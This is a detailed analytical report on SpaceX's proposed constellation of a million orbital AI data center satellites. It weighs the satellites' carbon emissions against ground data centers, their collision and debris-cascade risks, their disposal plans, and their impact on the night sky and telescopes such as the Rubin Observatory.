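Life-cycle studies add up the emissions from making, using and disposing of a product. Those published on orbital computing reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they compare satellites with ground data centers that run on different kinds of power.

Ohs and colleagues built a tool called ESpaS to compare the emissions of the same computer on Earth and in orbit over a five-year mission. On the ground, each kilowatt-hour caused emissions with the same warming effect as 34 grams of carbon dioxide. In orbit, the figure was 52 grams after a Starship launch and 66 after a Falcon 9 launch. A processor running at full load caused 1.6 to 2 times as many emissions in orbit as on Earth. They conclude that orbital computing won't have lower emissions than computing on the ground, even with better rockets. Processing images taken in space could be an exception,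 since it reduces how much data a satellite has to send.

This conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the computer on the ground runs on solar panels and batteries, which are much cleaner than the average grid. The second is that all the electricity passes through a battery, so the paper adds the battery's full carbon footprint to every kilowatt-hour. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit would rarely use its battery. The paper's figures for the solar panels alone are 14 grams per kilowatt-hour on Earth and 6 to 8 in orbit, so the battery explains why orbital power comes out worse. The battery assumption is more reasonable for SpaceX's 30-degree orbits, though even there a satellite would spend most of its time in sunlight.

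Sarwar, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Orbital AI Computing*, extended the tool to a real AI server, an Nvidia DGX H100 with eight GPUs. They found 162 grams per kilowatt-hour for a Starship launch and 198 for a Falcon 9, compared with the same 34 on the ground. Their totals for the whole system are about 240 and 300 grams. But they assume three to four times as much carbon per kilogram for launch and re-entry as Ohs and colleagues do, without explaining the difference. They acknowledge that the tool cannot compare a satellite with a data center on the grid.

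The outcome changes when the comparison includes grid or gas power. The average American power plant emits roughly 370 grams per kilowatt-hour, and gas plants emit 400 to 500. Even Sarwar and colleagues' higher total is below these figures.

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) compares the emissions from launching a 10-kg, 2-kilowatt computer with those from running it on gas power on the ground. The launch would produce about 630 kg of carbon dioxide on a Falcon 9 or 330 kg on a Starship, while gas power would produce about 8,000 kg a year. The paper concludes that the ground computer would emit about ten times as much over five years, but its own figures imply 60 to 120 times. The comparison is too favorable to orbit because it counts only carbon dioxide from burning fuel and assumes a computer that weighs 5 kg per kilowatt, far less than AI1 at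 14 to 25. Scientific American reported that Starcloud also claims a tenfold saving over data centers on land.

The ASCEND study, which the aerospace company Thales Alenia Space led for the European Commission, examined whether orbital data centers could help Europe reach net-zero emissions. It concluded in 2024 that they could cut emissions significantly only if Europe developed a rocket that emitted ten times less over its life cycle. Its long-term plan was for one gigawatt in orbit by 2050, less than a hundredth of what a million AI1s would supply.

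Andrew Wilson, a space sustainability researcher at Glasgow Caledonian University, has a much higher estimate for launches. He told Pultarova that each Starship flight produces about 76,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, 27 times the carbon dioxide from burning its methane. The article doesn't break the figure down, but it is so large that it probably includes high-altitude effects such as those of soot, whose net effect on the climate is still uncertain. At 76,000 tons per flight, 6,000 flights a year would produce about 456 million tons, nearly as much as gas plants would emit to power the same computers.

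### Replacing ground data centers or adding to them

None of the savings happen unless a satellite replaces computing that would otherwise have run on the ground. If it only adds to the total, all of its emissions are extra. The share of orbital computing that has to replace ground computing for carbon emissions to break even is:

break-even share = orbital emissions per kilowatt-hour ÷ ground emissions per kilowatt-hour

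The next table applies this to a three-ton AI1 that runs at 120 kilowatts for five years. It combines three estimates for a Starship launch with about 13 grams per kilowatt-hour for making the solar panels, based on Ohs and colleagues' figures. It assumes full 100-ton loads for Wilson's estimate and excludes manufacturing the chips and the rest of the satellite.

| Source of launch estimate | Orbital emissions (g/kWh) | Break-even share against gas (500 g) | Against the average U.S. grid (370 g) | Against solar and batteries (34 g) |
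|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohs and colleagues | 33 | 7% | 9% | 96% |
| Sarwar and colleagues | 90 | 18% | 24% | Impossible |
| Wilson | 447 | 89% | Impossible | Impossible |

On the two lower estimates, orbital data centers would cut carbon emissions even if only a quarter of their computing replaced work done in ground data centers on the average grid. They would save almost nothing, at best, if they replaced data centers running on solar power with batteries. On Wilson's estimate, 89% of the orbital computing would have to replace gas-powered computing on the ground to break even on emissions. That share would fall to 52% if AI1 were lighter, at 1.7 tons.

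An orbital data center's environmental impact should be compared with that of the power its developer would otherwise have used. *Environmentally-Conscious Cloud Orchestration Considering Geo-Distributed Data Centers* (2025) ties a data center's impact directly to its grid's mix of energy sources, which varies widely from place to place. A company that can't wait for a grid connection often installs gas turbines, which strengthens the case for orbit. But Forethought points out that such a company could also combine gas with solar panels and batteries. Grids will also probably get cleaner, so a satellite launched in 2035 may prevent fewer carbon emissions than one launched in 2028.

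The amount of computing on the ground that orbital data centers would replace depends partly on whether AI is limited more by chips or by electricity. If chips are the tightest limit, as they probably were in late 2026, every chip in orbit is one that nobody can install on Earth, so orbital computing would replace a nearly equal amount on the ground. If electricity is the tightest limit, companies would fill every available site on the ground and put additional chips in orbit, so most of the orbital computing would add to computing on the ground instead of replacing it.

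SpaceX's argument about a power shortage on Earth weakens its environmental claim, because a more severe shortage would leave fewer ground data centers for its satellites to replace. The claim is strongest if the shortage is mild enough that the data centers would otherwise have been built on the ground. Even then, if orbital computing became as cheap as Musk predicts, the low price would encourage customers to use more of it.

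A full constellation would also do more than replace existing data centers, because it would use more electricity than the 950 terawatt-hours that the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030. SpaceX is also still expanding its gas-powered computing on the ground.

Peter Howson, a researcher at Northumbria University, told Fast Company Middle East that the social and environmental consequences of orbital data centers would be "far greater" than those of the alternatives on Earth. That's hard to defend on carbon emissions alone if the alternative is a gas-powered data center. He may be right about the upper atmosphere, where a data center on the ground does almost no direct harm. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions doesn't repair ozone, so lower emissions alone wouldn't show that orbital data centers are better for the environment.

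### What SpaceX has promised

In its March response, SpaceX promised to study the effects of launches and re-entries with NASA and the National Science Foundation. It plans to time some re-entries to coincide with scientists' measurement campaigns. This would be useful because researchers rarely get to observe a known satellite burning up at a known time and place.

SpaceX also promised to start with "a significantly smaller number of satellites and re-entries" than the maximum, compare the measured effects with models, and make "any necessary adjustments" before scaling up. It didn't say how many satellites that meant, how long the first phase would last, or what level of ozone loss, soot or alumina would make it slow down. The response commits SpaceX to cooperating with researchers but lets the company decide what changes their results require.

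Phased deployment would be a poor test for slow-acting pollution. If SpaceX launched its first AI satellites in 2028 and they lasted five years, most wouldn't burn up until about 2033, and some of their alumina would take years more to reach the ozone layer. SpaceX could launch hundreds of thousands more satellites in the meantime. The effects of soot from launches would appear sooner, so the first phase would be a better test for them.

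Marais and Barker couldn't estimate metal pollution because SpaceX hasn't disclosed what its satellites are made of. SpaceX could make a first estimate possible before launching anything by listing each satellite's main materials by weight. Aaron Boley, who studies space pollution at the University of British Columbia, told Scientific American that there must be a way to protect companies' proprietary information while requiring them to reveal "what is being dumped in the atmosphere", Tangermann reported.

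## Can a million satellites avoid collisions?

SpaceX has so far kept its more than 10,000 Starlink satellites from a major collision, but they fly below 600 km, where air drag pulls dead satellites out of orbit within a few years. If SpaceX launches all million data center satellites, at least four-fifths of them will fly higher. A dead satellite there could stay in orbit for years, or for a century near the highest planned altitudes. The collision risk therefore depends on the satellites' number, altitude and failure rate.

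### How operators avoid collisions

Radars track most objects in low orbit that are larger than about 10 cm, and the U.S. military keeps a catalog of them. Starlink satellites also calculate their own positions from navigation signals. About once an hour, SpaceX publishes a forecast of each satellite's path and its uncertainty. Computers then search the forecasts for objects that will pass close to each other.

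That search produces a probability of collision. Two satellites forecast to pass 500 meters apart could still collide if each forecast may be off by a kilometer. When the probability exceeds the operator's threshold, one satellite fires its thrusters. A small push is enough if it comes early. Changing a satellite's speed by one centimeter per second twelve hours ahead shifts it by about 1.3 km along its orbit.

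NASA recommends a maneuver when the chance of a collision reaches 1 in 10,000. In its January application, SpaceX promised to act at 1 in 100,000 or less and to reduce the chance to 1 in a million or lower. Starlink satellites already use a threshold over 300 times lower than the 1-in-10,000 benchmark, according to *SpaceX за полгода выполнила 207 152 манёвра уклонения от столкновений Starlink* (Darth Sahara, 2026). That works out to about 1 in 3 million.

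Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. They made 148,696 in the previous six months. The increase doesn't prove that orbits became more dangerous, because an operator that lowers its threshold for maneuvering also maneuvers more. SpaceX had lowered its threshold before an earlier rise, according to de Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. A single satellite, China's experimental Honghu-2, caused 1,143 Starlink maneuvers in 2025, Bela reported in the South China Morning Post.

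At Starlink's 2025 average of about 40 maneuvers per satellite, a million satellites would make 40 million maneuvers a year, more than one a second. Automated systems could probably manage that, but the collision risk that remains after each maneuver is a bigger concern. FCC rules let an applicant count the collision risk as zero while a satellite can maneuver, but if each maneuver left a one-in-a-million chance of collision, 40 million would lead to about 40 collisions a year. At Starlink's current number of maneuvers, the same risk would lead to one collision every three years, so its collision-free record is too short to show that the remaining risk is much smaller.

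### The 0.005% figure

SpaceX told the FCC in March that "even basic math" refuted Amazon's warnings about crowding. It calculated that its constellation would take up only 0.005% of the 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km.

The arithmetic is correct. The March layout has 1,544 rings of satellites, and SpaceX treated each ring as a tube 1 km across. The rings average about 45,300 km in length, so their combined length is 70 million km. Each tube has a cross-section of 0.785 square kilometers, which gives a total volume of 55 million cubic kilometers, or 0.005% of the whole.

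But a share of volume doesn't measure collision risk, because satellites move at more than 7 km per second and their paths cross. In 2009, a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, collided about 790 km up, even though by SpaceX's method their two orbits took up about 0.000006% of the same volume.

SpaceX also said it would use narrow altitude bands to "minimize local density". Narrow bands leave more altitudes free for other operators, but they raise the density inside each band. One of the March groups puts 249,750 satellites into a layer 32 km thick, which makes it about 60 times as dense as the main Starlink shell was in June 2025.

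### Crowding in the dawn-dusk orbits

Spacing is tightest in the sun-synchronous rings, where the March layout put neighbors about 4 km apart, a distance they cover in half a second. This spacing can be safe while every satellite works, because the satellites in a ring travel in the same direction at the same speed.

A dead satellite would soon break the pattern, because drag would lower it slightly and lower orbits are faster. By a rough calculation, it would catch up with the satellite ahead within one to three days, after sinking less than 100 meters. SpaceX's AI1 has a 70-meter wingspan, so the working satellite would have to move out of the way, and the next one might have to as well.

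In May, SpaceX split each of these rings in two, which doubled the spacing between satellites to about 8 km but created a new hazard. *Rings in the Sky* (2026), which models the proposed constellations, assumes the two rings follow the day-night line in opposite directions. The rings would then cross each other above the equator, where satellites would meet almost head-on at nearly 15 km per second. A satellite from each ring would reach each crossing about once a second. SpaceX would have to time every satellite to pass through a gap in the other ring, or separate the rings slightly in altitude.

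The 30-degree satellites add more crossings. In the May layout, the top of each 30-degree band overlaps the bottom of a sun-synchronous band by 3 to 11 km. SpaceX could stagger the shells so that no two share an altitude, but some would then be less than a kilometer apart.

Blue Origin and Cowboy Space have requested sun-synchronous orbits at altitudes that overlap with SpaceX's. *Rings in the Sky* counts up to 598,720 SpaceX satellites in sun-synchronous orbits. At each altitude, only one inclination is sun-synchronous, and only two orbital planes follow the day-night line, one in each direction. The companies can therefore stay apart only by using different altitudes.

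SpaceX's three sun-synchronous bands cover only 92 km of the 1,500 km altitude range it requested, which supports its claim that others could fit in. But Blue Origin wants its orbital planes 5 to 10 km apart, and it couldn't keep that distance inside SpaceX's bands, where the shells are only about 2 km apart.

### If the maneuvers stopped

A severe solar storm or a software failure could leave many satellites unable to avoid each other. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, estimated how soon a collision could follow if all maneuvers in low orbit stopped. They used the same kind of equation that physicists use for colliding gas particles:

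collisions per second = ½ × n² × A × v × V

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometer, A is the target area that two satellites present to each other, v is their typical relative speed (about 10 km per second) and V is the volume of the shell. Because n is squared, doubling the number of satellites in a shell quadruples the collision rate.

For all tracked objects in low orbit, the expected wait for a possible collision, defined as two passing within 10 meters of each other, fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. For passes within about 5 meters, the 2025 wait was 23 days. Simulations of the objects' actual orbits produced close approaches at rates within a factor of two of those given by the formula used to estimate the waits.

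For the main Starlink shell alone, the formula gives a wait of 11 days. For SpaceX's group of 249,750 satellites, with the same target area, it gives less than four minutes. That estimate is too pessimistic for the first hours of a failure, because the formula assumes random positions and SpaceX's satellites would start in an orderly pattern. Drag would scramble that pattern only gradually, which would give SpaceX some time to regain control.

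A solar storm heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases the drag on satellites unpredictably. During the storm of May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit maneuvered within three days. Thiele and colleagues report that position forecasts can be off by several kilometers in such conditions. In SpaceX's densest rings, that error could equal the gap between two satellites.

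### Satellites that fail

In March, SpaceX said it had only one inactive satellite in orbit. But the astronomer Jonathan McDowell found that 1.3% of all Starlinks launched had failed, compared with 0.3% for OneWeb, a rival internet constellation. Both statements can be true because relatively few of the Starlink failures affected the satellite's ability to steer or leave orbit, and drag soon brings down those that lose control.

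In its May letter, SpaceX estimated that a dead data center satellite would fall from 550 km in 1.2 years and from 585 km in 1.9 years. It gave no times for higher orbits. Combining its figures with a standard model of the atmosphere suggests about six months from 500 km, five to ten years from 700 km and roughly a century from 1,000 km. These times vary with the Sun's activity. They are shorter than for most satellites because AI satellites have very large solar panels for their weight and so experience more drag.

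The table shows how many dead satellites would eventually be in orbit if a full constellation flew at a single altitude and retired 200,000 satellites a year.

| Share that fail and lose control | New dead satellites per year | In orbit at 500 km | In orbit at 700 km | In orbit at 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000–20,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 100 | 1,000–2,000 | 20,000 |

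The totals for 1,000 km would take about a century to build up. A 1% failure rate would leave about 40,000 dead satellites after 20 years, and a 0.1% rate would leave about 4,000. SpaceX's layout has room for about half a million satellites in the bands near 1,000 km.

SpaceX also told the FCC that a dead satellite below 600 km would have a 0.03% to 0.07% chance of hitting a large object before it fell out of orbit. The shells there would hold up to 200,000 satellites, so a 1% failure rate would mean 400 dead satellites a year and a collision every four to nine years. With a 0.1% failure rate, there would be a collision every 36 to 94 years.

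These odds are based on only 100 of each satellite's 800 square meters. The rest is mostly solar panels, and SpaceX says its tests showed that an impact on the thin panels produces very little debris. That is a reasonable argument for excluding them when a stray fragment hits a panel, but less so when a panel hits the body of a working satellite. If the risk rises in proportion to area, counting the whole satellite would raise the odds to between 0.2% and 0.6%, above the FCC's limit of 0.1%.

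Small debris could also disable satellites. The FCC allows a 1% chance that a debris strike will prevent a satellite's disposal, which would strand 10,000 satellites in every generation of a million. If SpaceX meets its own limit of 0.01%, that number would fall to 100.

### How one collision leads to others

When two satellites collide at 10 km per second, they break into a cloud of fragments that spreads around the whole orbit. Some of these fragments are big enough to destroy another satellite, which produces more fragments. Atmospheric drag removes debris, but if collisions create fragments faster than drag removes them, the amount of debris keeps growing even if nobody launches anything else. People often call this the Kessler syndrome, an idea that dates from a 1978 paper by Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais.

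Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, calculated how many satellites a constellation can have before this happens. In simplified form, the limit is proportional to:

(air density × drag on each fragment) ÷ (dangerous fragments per breakup × collision area)

Lewis assumed 112 dangerous fragments per breakup. Air density makes the biggest difference between orbits, since the air at 1,000 km is roughly 200 times thinner than at 500 km. He calculated two limits for each altitude. Between the two limits, the amount of debris grows and then levels off. Above the higher limit, it grows without end, which he calls a runaway.

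SpaceX's constellation exceeded the runaway limit even on generous assumptions. Lewis assumed that no other objects were in orbit, that only 1% of satellites failed, and that avoidance maneuvers always worked and prevented 99% of collisions. He first modeled the satellites as ordinary Starlinks, then repeated the test with the mass of 3,000 kg and area of 800 square meters that SpaceX gave the FCC, and got the same result.

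Blue Origin's Project Sunrise also failed the test. Lewis assumed 300 satellites at 1,800 km, the smallest ring and the highest altitude in Blue Origin's application, and found a runaway limit of less than one satellite. The limit is so low because the air there is so thin that fragments stay in orbit almost indefinitely, and the model sets no time limit. Blue Origin's planned internet constellation, TeraWave, stayed below both limits with 5,280 satellites.

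A runaway cascade can take decades or centuries to develop, according to Thiele and colleagues, who compare the near-term effect of a major collision to a large oil spill. Lewis's model assumes that every retired satellite comes down through lower orbits, while SpaceX wants to send many of them up. His result is strong evidence that the full constellation would be unsafe if SpaceX ran it as he assumes, but it doesn't predict when the trouble would start.

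### Where old satellites would go

SpaceX plans a controlled reentry for every satellite orbiting below 600 km. For higher satellites, it asked for an exception to the FCC's five-year rule so that it could also move them to "graveyard" orbits above 2,000 km or orbits around the Sun. The FCC put off a decision on that request when it approved the constellation in November.

SpaceX gave two main reasons for raising retired satellites to higher orbits instead of letting them burn up. The satellites don't pass through the busiest orbits a second time, and they don't add metal particles to the atmosphere. SpaceX also suggested that someone might eventually recycle the satellites.

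If all 800,000 satellites above 600 km moved up to graveyard orbits when they retired, about 160,000 would arrive each year. SpaceX promised that each would have less than a 1% chance of a collision over 100 years. At that limit, each year's arrivals could have up to 1,600 collisions in a century, at altitudes where drag removes almost nothing.

Raising a satellite for disposal also takes much more fuel than lowering it. SpaceX told the FCC it would reserve enough fuel to change a satellite's speed by at least 50 meters per second during disposal. That would lower a satellite near 725 km by about 95 km, but raising it to 2,000 km takes nearly 600 meters per second. Reaching an orbit around the Sun takes about 3 km per second with a conventional rocket engine, or more than 7 with efficient but weak electric thrusters like Starlink's. The reserve is a minimum, and SpaceX promised in its January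 application to carry enough fuel for either direction, but it hasn't shown how much the higher satellites would carry.

The Secure World Foundation warned that long-lived disposal orbits could leave regions that now have few objects crowded for a long time. It added that operators may be unable to fix a failed attempt to reach solar orbit. A satellite that fails on the way up may stay in orbit for centuries, whereas it will still fall within years if it fails while descending from 700 km.

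Blue Origin did not include the five-year rule among its main waiver requests. Unless it gets an exception, it will have to bring down even its highest satellites, at 1,800 km, within five years of retirement. This would keep retired satellites from accumulating in orbit, but they would have to descend through the altitudes SpaceX wants to use. A satellite that failed at 1,800 km would stay there for many centuries.

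The rule is poorly suited to constellations this large. It allows an operator to shut a satellite down and let it drift for up to five years. If satellites worked for five years and then drifted for five, there would be as many drifting as working, which in SpaceX's case would mean another million. Lewis found that steering satellites all the way down, as SpaceX does with Starlinks, was safer.

That method has worked on a much smaller scale. SpaceX deliberately brought down 260 Starlinks in six months, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026). A full constellation of data centers would retire that many in less than 12 hours.

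### Rockets and crewed spacecraft

SpaceX promised to give NASA the deployment schedule it had asked for, leave gaps for rockets by limiting the number of orbital planes, and choose orbits that make the gaps repeat. SpaceX said it had already moved satellites out of the way of Amazon's launches.

The constellation's effect on launches depends on how close a rocket may fly to a satellite. Between 30 degrees north and south, which includes Cape Canaveral in Florida, a vertical column 50 km wide would contain about three of SpaceX's 30-degree satellites at any moment under the March layout. A rocket that had to stay 25 km from every satellite would therefore struggle to find a gap on its way above 700 km. If 1 km were enough, it could usually find one. Amazon's "wall" is realistic for rockets that need wide safety margins, but accurate position data would allow narrower ones.

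The International Space Station orbits below all the proposed shells, but SpaceX's satellites would have to pass its altitude on the way up. SpaceX says a Starlink takes 15 to 17 days to climb to its working orbit. If the new satellites took as long, nearly 9,000 would be climbing at any time, at 550 replacements a day. SpaceX coordinates Starlink's climbs past the station's altitude with NASA and with China's human spaceflight agency, which operates its own station.

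### Evidence that could establish a safe number

SpaceX's best safeguard is its plan to start below 600 km. If design flaws cause satellites to fail there, drag would remove them within about two years. But operating at that altitude can't show how satellites will perform at 1,000 km, where they would face more radiation and different debris. SpaceX also can't observe a full five-year life until about 2033 if it starts launching in 2028.

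Sharing position data also helps, but only if other operators share theirs. In October, SpaceX called unshared data the main collision hazard in low orbit, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026). The complaint is fair, since poor communication between operators contributed to the 2009 collision. But it doesn't apply to SpaceX's own dead satellites, which can't report their positions or move.

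The safe number of satellites varies with altitude. In Lewis's model, for example, the runaway limit at 700 km is 16,824 Starlink-sized satellites, while SpaceX's layout has nearly 500,000 larger ones between 686 and 744 km. For a better estimate, independent researchers would need to simulate SpaceX's actual shells, its disposal plan and the other proposed constellations together. They would also need SpaceX to publish how many satellites lose control at each age, how close its near misses are, and how accurate its forecasts are during solar storms.

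If fewer than one in 1,000 satellites below 600 km failed uncontrolled over five years, that would be good evidence for expanding there. Near 1,000 km, the same failure rate could leave thousands of dead satellites in orbit within a few decades. SpaceX would need to show that it could retrieve them, or achieve a failure rate far lower than any large constellation has reported.

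## What the constellations would do to the night sky and to astronomy

Astronomers can work around tens of thousands of faint satellites, but a million would leave trails in most long-exposure images for much of the night, even if SpaceX made every satellite too dim to see with the naked eye. Whether people would also see them depends on their brightness, and the values assumed in published simulations of SpaceX's constellation differ by a factor of up to about 1,000.

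### What makes a satellite bright

A satellite shines by reflecting sunlight. Its brightness depends on its size, its surface, its distance, and the angle between the Sun, the satellite and the observer. A matte surface scatters light in all directions, while a shiny one reflects it in a narrow beam, so most people see little and a few see a bright flash, called a glint. Doubling the distance makes a satellite look a quarter as bright.

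Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, and a higher number means a fainter object. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026), a study from the European Southern Observatory, reports that BlueBird satellites, which connect directly to mobile phones, have a magnitude of about 3.1 when seen from 550 km. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) wants satellites at that altitude to be fainter than magnitude 7. A BlueBird is therefore 3.9 magnitudes, or about 36 times, brighter than that limit.

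Altitude also affects how long a satellite stays visible. People can see one only when they are in darkness and it is still in sunlight. For a satellite directly overhead, sunlight ends when the Sun is this far below the observer's horizon:

cos(angle) = 6,378 ÷ (6,378 + altitude in km)

A satellite directly overhead stays sunlit until the Sun is 23 degrees below the horizon if it orbits at 550 km, or 30 degrees if it orbits at 1,000 km. At the equator, the Sun sinks about 15 degrees an hour, so the lower satellite goes dark about an hour and a half after sunset and the higher one after two hours. Satellites near the horizon, in the direction of the Sun, can stay lit for twice as long.

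Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits are in sunlight nearly all the time, but people at low latitudes would lose sight of them as the Earth turned. By a rough calculation, satellites at an altitude of 1,000 km would drop below the horizon at the equator by about 8 p.m. and return before dawn. The American Astronomical Society (AAS) told the FCC that Blue Origin's satellites would be lit all night as seen from many observatories, but at the big telescopes in Chile they would be below the horizon for much of the night. Near the poles, some of the satellites would always be above the horizon.

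### How many satellites people could see

*Rings in the Sky*, by Boley, Lawler and Rein, gives the most detailed estimates for the naked eye. Its authors treated each satellite as a matte ball with a cross-section of 800 square meters, the area SpaceX gave the FCC, that reflects 20% of the sunlight hitting it. They assumed Blue Origin's and Cowboy Space's satellites were the same size. This table shows an evening in midwinter at 30 degrees latitude, about as far from the equator as Houston or northern Chile:

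| | Time | Brighter than magnitude 5, at least 10° above the horizon | Brighter than magnitude 0, whole sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 6 p.m. | 75,000–79,000 | 3,900–5,100 |
| Blue Origin | 6 p.m. | 5,700–6,000 | 210–280 |
| Cowboy Space | 7 p.m. | 1,500 | 93–320 |
| Stars | Any dark hour | 470 | About 1 |

On these assumptions, satellites would far outnumber stars. At middle latitudes, the rings would be most prominent in winter, when it is already dark at 6 p.m. In summer, they would be highest during daylight. SpaceX's 30-degree orbits would fill much of the sky in the tropics and subtropics, but seen from 50 degrees latitude, those satellites would never rise more than about 10 degrees above the horizon. In Inuvik, in northern Canada, people could see part of Blue Origin's ring at all hours in midwinter.

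The SpaceX figures are probably too high because the simulation fills every position in SpaceX's May layout, about 20% more than the cap of one million, and includes none of the dimming measures SpaceX plans. By the paper's formula, a half-lit satellite 1,000 km overhead would have a magnitude of about 0.8, or 500 times the IAU's recommended brightness limit at that altitude. The paper presents the matte ball as a reference case, and a well-designed satellite should easily be dimmer than that.

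Hainaut assumed much fainter satellites, with magnitudes of 7, 6 or 5 when seen from 550 km. He found that nearly 2,000 of SpaceX's satellites would be visible to the naked eye about an hour after sunset if they were brighter than the magnitude 7 target. The paper gives that result for magnitude 5 in one place and magnitude 6 in another. A dark sky has a few thousand visible stars, so in either case the satellites would be a conspicuous minority of the visible points of light.

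Two other papers describe data centers with about 20,000 times the area SpaceX gave the FCC. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* predicts that satellites of 15 square kilometers would have magnitudes of −7 to −5.5, brighter than Venus. *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites* (2026) warns that moonlight could make satellites with 16 square kilometers of panels a problem all night, even in the Earth's shadow. The full Moon is about 14 magnitudes fainter than the Sun, so a satellite that met SpaceX's target in sunlight would be near magnitude 21 in moonlight, far too faint to see by eye.

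### How many images the trails would spoil

Telescopes collect light for seconds or minutes, so a moving satellite leaves a bright line across the image. Hainaut simulated five-minute exposures with FORS2, a camera with a narrow field of view on the Very Large Telescope in Chile. He assumed that the satellites were at magnitude 7 and that the Sun was 21 degrees below the horizon, well after dark.

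An average image would have about 4 trails if the telescope pointed straight up and 11 or 12 if it pointed low on the Sun's side of the sky. The trails would ruin 6% to 16% of the image area, and up to 28% in the most crowded parts of the sky. By comparison, the observatory loses about 10% of its data to bad weather and less than 3% to equipment failures.

Hainaut found that losses would be below 1% for only two hours a night in spring and autumn, four hours in winter, and not at all in summer. He spread the sun-synchronous satellites evenly around the Earth instead of placing them on the day-night line, so he probably overstated the losses around midnight and understated them in twilight.

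The total number of satellites matters as much as their brightness. Hainaut calculated that about 60,000 satellites at magnitude 7 would spoil less than 1% of the image area. All operators together would have to stay below about 100,000 satellites to keep losses no higher than those from equipment failures. A tenth of Starmind's satellites could reach that limit. Blue Origin's 51,600 would fit within it on their own, but not easily alongside the Starlinks and other constellations already planned.

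### The Rubin Observatory

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is especially vulnerable. It is surveying the southern sky for ten years with a camera that covers an area more than 40 times the size of the full Moon. The camera has 189 light-sensitive chips with tightly packed electronics, and a satellite bright enough to overload one chip also creates false "ghost" trails elsewhere in the image.

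Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory*, simulated a year of the survey with the layout SpaceX filed in March. They found:

| Measure | Full constellation | One-tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit trails per night | About 60,000 | About 6,000 |
| Trails brighter than magnitude 7 | 84% | 84% |
| Average share of image lost in twilight | 6.9% | 2.3% |
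| Worst single image | 96% lost | 87% lost |

On some nights, 80% of images would contain at least one sunlit satellite, but the yearly average would be about 20%. About 82% of images would lose nothing. Cutting the constellation by 90% would reduce twilight losses by only two-thirds, partly because one very bright trail can ruin much of an image.

Most of the damage would come in twilight, when Rubin takes a quarter of its images. Astronomers use those hours to look for asteroids that orbit close to the Sun, including some that could hit the Earth. They typically need six observations to confirm a new object. If each observation had an independent 7% chance of being lost, about a third of the objects would lose at least one, though later images could fill some of the gaps.

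The satellites in this simulation may be too bright. Jangid and colleagues gave each one a 400-kilowatt solar array, or about 1,700 square meters, twice the total area SpaceX reported in May. SpaceX has since told the FCC that the area could reach 1,500 square meters, so the assumption may prove close. They also tilted the panels 20 degrees toward the Earth, so people on the ground would see more of the sunlit side. The typical simulated satellite is near magnitude 6, with glints at magnitude 2 to 4. Halving the area would make it about 0.8 magnitudes fainter.

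Hainaut's results for Rubin depend much more on brightness. At magnitude 7, the camera would lose 1% to 3% of each 15-second image, and about twice that in the 30-second exposures Rubin now plans. At magnitude 6, losses would be 39% with the telescope pointing straight up and effectively total lower in the sky. Hainaut estimates higher losses than Jangid and colleagues because he assumes that an overloaded chip can ruin much of the image, or all of it at magnitude 5. For all but the very brightest satellites, Jangid and colleagues count as lost only a strip 100 arcseconds wide, which is less than 1% of the camera's field.

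The two papers disagree even more about the sky's background glow. Jangid and colleagues calculate that the satellites could make the sky more than ten times brighter in moonless twilight. Hainaut finds that sunlight reflected by magnitude 7 satellites and then scattered by the air would add only 0.1% to 0.2%. The larger figure includes light that reaches the telescope directly from every sunlit satellite, although Rubin would record much of that light as separate trails. Jangid and colleagues also assume brighter satellites and a worse time of night. Their tenfold estimate is weak evidence until someone runs both methods with the same satellites.

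### Telescopes in space

The Hubble Space Telescope orbits below 500 km, so it would look out through all of the proposed constellations. The James Webb Space Telescope is 1.5 million km away and would be unaffected. *Rings in the Sky* warns that making satellites dimmer from the ground could make matters worse for telescopes in orbit. Tilting a shiny surface only redirects the reflected light, possibly toward a space telescope.

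NASA is also concerned that the satellites' lasers could interfere with star trackers, the small cameras that spacecraft use to work out which way they are pointing. SpaceX has promised to share the lasers' technical details with NASA and develop ways to avoid such interference.

### Can such large satellites reach magnitude 7?

SpaceX told the FCC in March that brightness was a "core design criterion" and that it aimed for magnitude 7 in normal operation. It was testing three main remedies:

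- **Tilting.** After sunset, a panel that faces the Sun squarely also leans slightly toward the ground below. Tipping it up can hide its bright side from people underneath. A tilt of 20 degrees away from the Sun would cost about 6% of the panel's power.
- **Shading.** SpaceX could keep sunlight off the satellite's body and radiators. Radiators usually have white coatings to reflect sunlight. A black one would look dimmer but would heat up more in the Sun, so shading it or turning its edge to the Sun is better.
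- **Fewer planes per shell.** This doesn't make a satellite dimmer, but it gathers the satellites into narrow, predictable arcs that telescopes can try to avoid.

The third remedy would help with only part of SpaceX's constellation. As of March, its 30-degree shells were planned with 30 planes each and would cover large areas of sky. *Rings in the Sky* finds that even the satellites in the sun-synchronous rings would be too spread out for telescopes to avoid if their planes could vary by 10 degrees either way. Jangid and colleagues think Rubin could substantially cut its twilight losses by pointing east in the evening and west in the morning, but this would limit which parts of the sky it could study.

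SpaceX has had some success dimming its Starlink satellites by using less reflective materials and tilting shiny parts away from the Earth, according to *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy*. But the AAS told the FCC that SpaceX set a goal of magnitude 7 in 2020, and that measurements published in 2025 show most Starlink satellites are still brighter than that.

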